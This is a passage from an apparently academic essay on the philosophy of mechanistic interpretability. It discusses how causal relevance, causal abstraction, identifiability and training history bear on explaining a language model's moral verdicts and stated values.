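Craver and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary. A part can fail it because it is redundant, as one kidney does when the other takes over, or because it has to stay fixed for the rest to work. A bicycle can't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket and adjusting the bracket doesn't propel the bicycle. Similarly, a model's verdict may depend on a head that adds the same vector on every prompt, even though changing the prompt never changes what the head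 adds.

### Whether "between" is enough

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that this reply gives up what made the original idea interesting because it reduces constitution to ordinary causation, since the task becomes finding the causes between an input and an output. Changing the worm's pattern of response, rather than triggering it, would require rewiring its brain. For a language model, the equivalent would be fine-tuning.

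They also object that passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for a part to be relevant, so failing it doesn't rule out blood flow or neuron N. This matters less for language models. If no setting of N changes any answer on a set of prompts, N doesn't lie between those prompts and the verdicts, even if the formal test can't show that N is irrelevant.

Their counterexample matters more in practice. Adapted to a language model, it involves a head H and a second head O, which is active whenever the act in the prompt is bad.

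| Topic of the prompt | When H is active | When the model answers "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Always | When H and O are both active |
| Lying | Never | When H is active |
| Promises | When the act is bad | When O is active |

Switching component H off on prompts about theft removes the answer "wrong", and switching it on for prompts about lying produces that answer. On prompts about promises, H is active whenever the model answers "wrong". H passes all three tests, at matching activation values. But the badness of the act never affects the verdict through H, because the badness doesn't affect H on prompts about theft or lying, and H doesn't affect the verdict on prompts about promises.

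Researchers can avoid this mistake by running all the experiments on the same pairs of prompts. Activation patching uses such pairs, since it measures a head's indirect effect by inserting the head's value from the other prompt in the pair. H's indirect effect is zero on all three topics.

Baumgartner and Casini also doubt that the bicycle bracket lies causally between pedalling and moving, since pedalling has no effect on it. If fixed conditions count anyway, gravity and road friction seem to count too. One could count only the fixed conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but the revised account no longer refers to a whole with parts. The boundary between parts and surroundings is at least easy to draw for a language model, because the network has a definite list of components.

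Their own proposal, the No De-Coupling theory, bases its definition on the original objection. A part belongs to a mechanism if it is in a minimal set of parts that cannot be separated from the whole. This means that every cause that changes the whole's activity, including any cause discovered later, must also change at least one member of the set. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different sets, but the bracket does not.

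To apply this to the wallet head, a researcher would choose a set of components that includes it, then try to change the judging without changing anything in the set. One success would rule out that set, although the head might still belong to another set that passes. Repeated failures would support the claim without proving it. The final hidden state passes easily, because the log-odds can change only if that state or the vectors for the output words change. But we learn little from this about how the model reached the verdict.

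These accounts call for similar experiments on a head whose output varies between prompts, but they differ on components whose output is constant. Craver and colleagues would include such a head if the verdict depends on it, while Baumgartner and Casini would treat it as a background condition.

### How much detail to include

A part can be relevant to an effect but too specific or too general to explain it well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the target was coloured would be too general, since the bird ignores blue targets. The target's redness is proportional to the effect,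 meaning that it includes what made the difference and no more.

Suppose that whenever a model's hidden state has a position above 2 along a benevolence direction, the model advises a team leader not to give a struggling employee overtime. On one prompt, three neurons contribute 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4 to that position, for a total of 2.8.

| Proposed explanation | Could it be false and the advice the same? | Could it be true and the advice different? |
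|---|---|---|
| The first neuron contributed exactly 1.5 | Yes, 1.4 would have been enough | Yes, if the others had contributed less than 0.5 in total |
| The position along the direction was above 2 | No | No |
| The model favours benevolence | Yes, if something else raised the position | Yes, if this prompt doesn't activate the preference |

In this example, the direction is the proportional cause. The first neuron made a difference, because without it the position would have been only 1.3. But on another prompt, different neurons could push the position above 2 and produce the same advice. Explaining the exact probability of the advice would require giving the position itself.

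This assumes that only the total matters to later layers. A researcher can test the assumption by lowering the first neuron's contribution by 0.5 and raising the second's by 0.5, which keeps the total the same. If the advice changes, later layers respond to something in the individual neurons that the total omits.

A circuit shows how the description of the employee led to a position above 2, for example through heads that copied information about the employee's difficulties to the last token. The direction doesn't show this, so a full account can include both. Listing the exact output of forty heads would usually be too detailed, but describing what each group of heads does might not be.

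### When "the model favours benevolence" explains something

A statement that a model holds a value may only summarise what the model says. To explain the model's answers, the statement has to refer to something inside the model that produces them. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes a suitable requirement from the philosopher Martin Davies. If a network places the Eiffel Tower in Paris in response to many differently worded questions, it may have memorised each wording separately, or a single "causal common factor" may produce all the answers. The network has what Davies calls tacit knowledge of the fact only in the second case.

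The two kinds of network can give identical answers, but they respond differently to interventions. Changing a common factor changes the answer to every wording of a question, whereas changing one memorised association changes only one answer. Budding discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Its answers to related prompts changed too, and it described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. She considers this preliminary evidence of a common factor.

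By the same standard, a model favours benevolence in an explanatory sense if one internal factor contributes to its benevolent answers across many dilemmas. Han and colleagues found benevolence vectors that could be such factors. To test one, a researcher would need to remove the contribution it normally makes and check whether benevolent answers to varied dilemmas all become less likely.

The search for components also needs an accurate description of the behaviour to be explained. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) compares searching inside a model without a good account of its behaviour to studying organic chemistry without knowing any biology. If a model's questionnaire ratings favour benevolence but its advice doesn't, there is no general preference to explain, and the search should start from either the ratings or the advice.

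### Testing a high-level description

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a simple description is true of a network. Geiger and colleagues point out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a neural network, since we can read all its weights. But we lack a description that people can understand and that matches what happens inside it.

The method starts with a high-level causal model, which has a few variables and rules that connect them. An alignment then links each variable to part of the network, and each of the variable's values to a set of activations. It ignores parts of the network that match no variable, merges parts that match the same variable, and merges activations that count as the same value. For example, activations of 2.4 and 2.8 could both count as "above 2", just as crimson and scarlet both count as "red".

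Researchers test the alignment by making the same swap in the high-level model and in the network. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the 4 with this 9 in the first calculation should give 9 + 5 = 14. If copying a particular hidden activation from the second run into the first also makes the network output 14, this is evidence that the activation holds the intermediate sum.

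Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the high-level model and the network agree. The next example applies it to a moral verdict. Suppose a model calls an act wrong if it harms someone without consent or breaks a promise:

`W = harm and no consent`
`verdict is "wrong" if W or a broken promise`

Harm, consent and a broken promise can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible acts and 64 ordered pairs for swapping. The hypothesis is that a certain head carries W. The table compares three invented networks that give the right verdict on all eight acts.

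| What the head actually carries | Agreement on all 64 swaps | Agreement on the 12 swaps that should change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without consent (W) | 64 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| The finished verdict | 40 (63%) | 9 (75%) |
| Nothing that affects the verdict | 52 (81%) | 0 |

The swaps can distinguish these networks even though ordinary accuracy can't. But a single percentage for all swaps can be misleading. A head with no effect reaches 81% because most swaps shouldn't change the verdict. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on the swaps that ought to change it, or compare the result with that of an irrelevant component.

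Geiger and colleagues describe mediation analysis as a simple case of causal abstraction, with a chain of three variables: the input, the component and the output. Studies of values could test richer causal models. For example, Freedman and Toni's equation for choices between two drugs has a separate term for safety. A researcher could look for a direction that carries this term, copy its value from one choice to another, and check whether the log-odds change by the amount the equation predicts.

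### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the data. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

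Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively through possible explanations. Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

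The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted with an interchange accuracy of 100%, in 159 different ways altogether.

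This variety arises partly because researchers can choose what an activation means. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 1 when both are true. The criteria allow a cut-off at 0.2, under which the neuron computes "at least one is true", or a cut-off at 0.7, under which it computes "both are true".

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which must use the same components for many tasks, allow fewer explanations.

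The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model.

Each circuit was tested in isolation, which shows that it is sufficient for the task but not that the whole network relies on it. The circuits also did not have to be minimal, so some probably differ only in connections that have no effect. The result for algorithms is stronger evidence because it comes from interventions on the complete network.

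Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatic one is that if an explanation predicts and controls the behaviour, it may not matter that others do too. A second is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one. A third is to set stricter requirements, for example that an explanation account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

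The pragmatic reply is reasonable if the goal is only to adjust a model's advice, but not if the goal is to predict its judgments in unfamiliar cases, because two explanations that make the same predictions for every theft prompt may make different ones for prompts about cruelty. The best response is to find prompts or interventions for which the remaining explanations make different predictions, and to write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" until only one explanation is left.

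### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions their evidence needs to support their explanation. For example, if copying a head's output changes a verdict, researchers can measure the size of the change. To claim that the head belongs to the model's normal mechanism, they must also assume that the copied activity didn't act through a dormant pathway and that the score measures disapproval.

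One recommendation is for researchers to state whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. The idea comes from econometrics, where this is routine.

Their evidence that the field needs such a rule is mixed, though the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on it. In an audit of ten papers, one coder found no section on identification assumptions and judged that eight papers at least partly used a performance measure as a substitute. A second audit reported no such section in any of 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what the main text contained. Either 19 or 26 of the abstracts made the substitution, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements between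 coders.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoder features in their explanations often assume that the autoencoder has found the model's basic units. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features could be broken down into combinations of others. A "fairness feature" may therefore be a product of the autoencoder's size. Repeating the analysis with autoencoders of several sizes would show whether the finding holds.

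### Explaining an answer or understanding the system

Philosophers also disagree about what interpretability research should aim for. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook think that explaining outputs one at a time isn't enough. They argue that if a system has to be safe in new situations, researchers need to know its functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. They recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing an ability into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and putting those parts back together to see whether they account for the whole ability.

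One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name explain the mistake, and a researcher who knew about them could have predicted it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

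Research on stated values has mostly divided models into components and located the relevant ones, with less work on how those components function together. The ten attention heads studied by Liga and colleagues come closest to the kind of explanation Kästner and Crook want. Because these heads contribute to verdicts on both theft and bad manners, researchers can predict that weakening the heads to soften a model's moral verdicts will also soften its verdicts on etiquette. But the heads account for only part of the model's preference, so a full explanation of how the components work together is still far off.

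*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "level" in a different sense, taken from cognitive science. Researchers can study the function that shaped a system, the solution it uses, or how its weights and units carry out that solution. These levels don't correspond to component size. For example, "the model weighs harm against consent" describes a solution that a single head or a large circuit might carry out. An explanation can therefore be complete at one level and leave questions at the others unanswered.

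### When training is the better explanation

The roundworm's neurons explain how it backs away from a touch, while its evolution and development explain why it has those neurons. Language models can be explained in the same two ways. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) lists temporal scope as one way explanations of these models differ, and treats the analysis of training as a separate approach from mechanistic interpretability.

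It may seem that training can't add anything once we know the weights w. For a given prompt x and training history T:

`P(V | w, x, T) = P(V | w, x)`

Given the weights and the prompt, information about the training or about any head or neuron doesn't help predict the verdict V. But an earlier cause can explain an effect even when a later stage of the process is enough to predict it.

The right level and size of component depend on the contrast one wants to explain. If a model calls keeping a lost wallet wrong but returning it acceptable, its training alone can't explain the difference, because the training is the same for both prompts. The explanation has to include how the model processes the two prompts differently. If two versions of a model give different verdicts on the same prompt, the difference in their training is a natural place to start, and a component helps to show how that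 difference led to the verdicts.

Training is an especially good candidate explanation when many models agree. Huang and colleagues' ten models all made nearly the same choices, and an attention head in one model can't explain that because the other nine don't contain it. Similar training data and similar feedback from human raters could explain the agreement, as could the questions themselves if one action in each was plainly better. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the same questions to models before and after the training that turns them into assistants.

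Saying that a model gave an answer "because of its training" usually explains little, since this would be equally true if it had given the opposite answer. A useful explanation identifies the part of the training that made the difference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did this for political opinions by controlling which opinions each copy of a model was trained on. Their experiment therefore supports a causal claim about training, just as patching supports one about an attention head.

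Training examples alone may not fully explain a change in a model's opinions. They explain why its opinion on one topic changed, but the neurons shared by the topics help explain why the change spread to topics the examples didn't cover.
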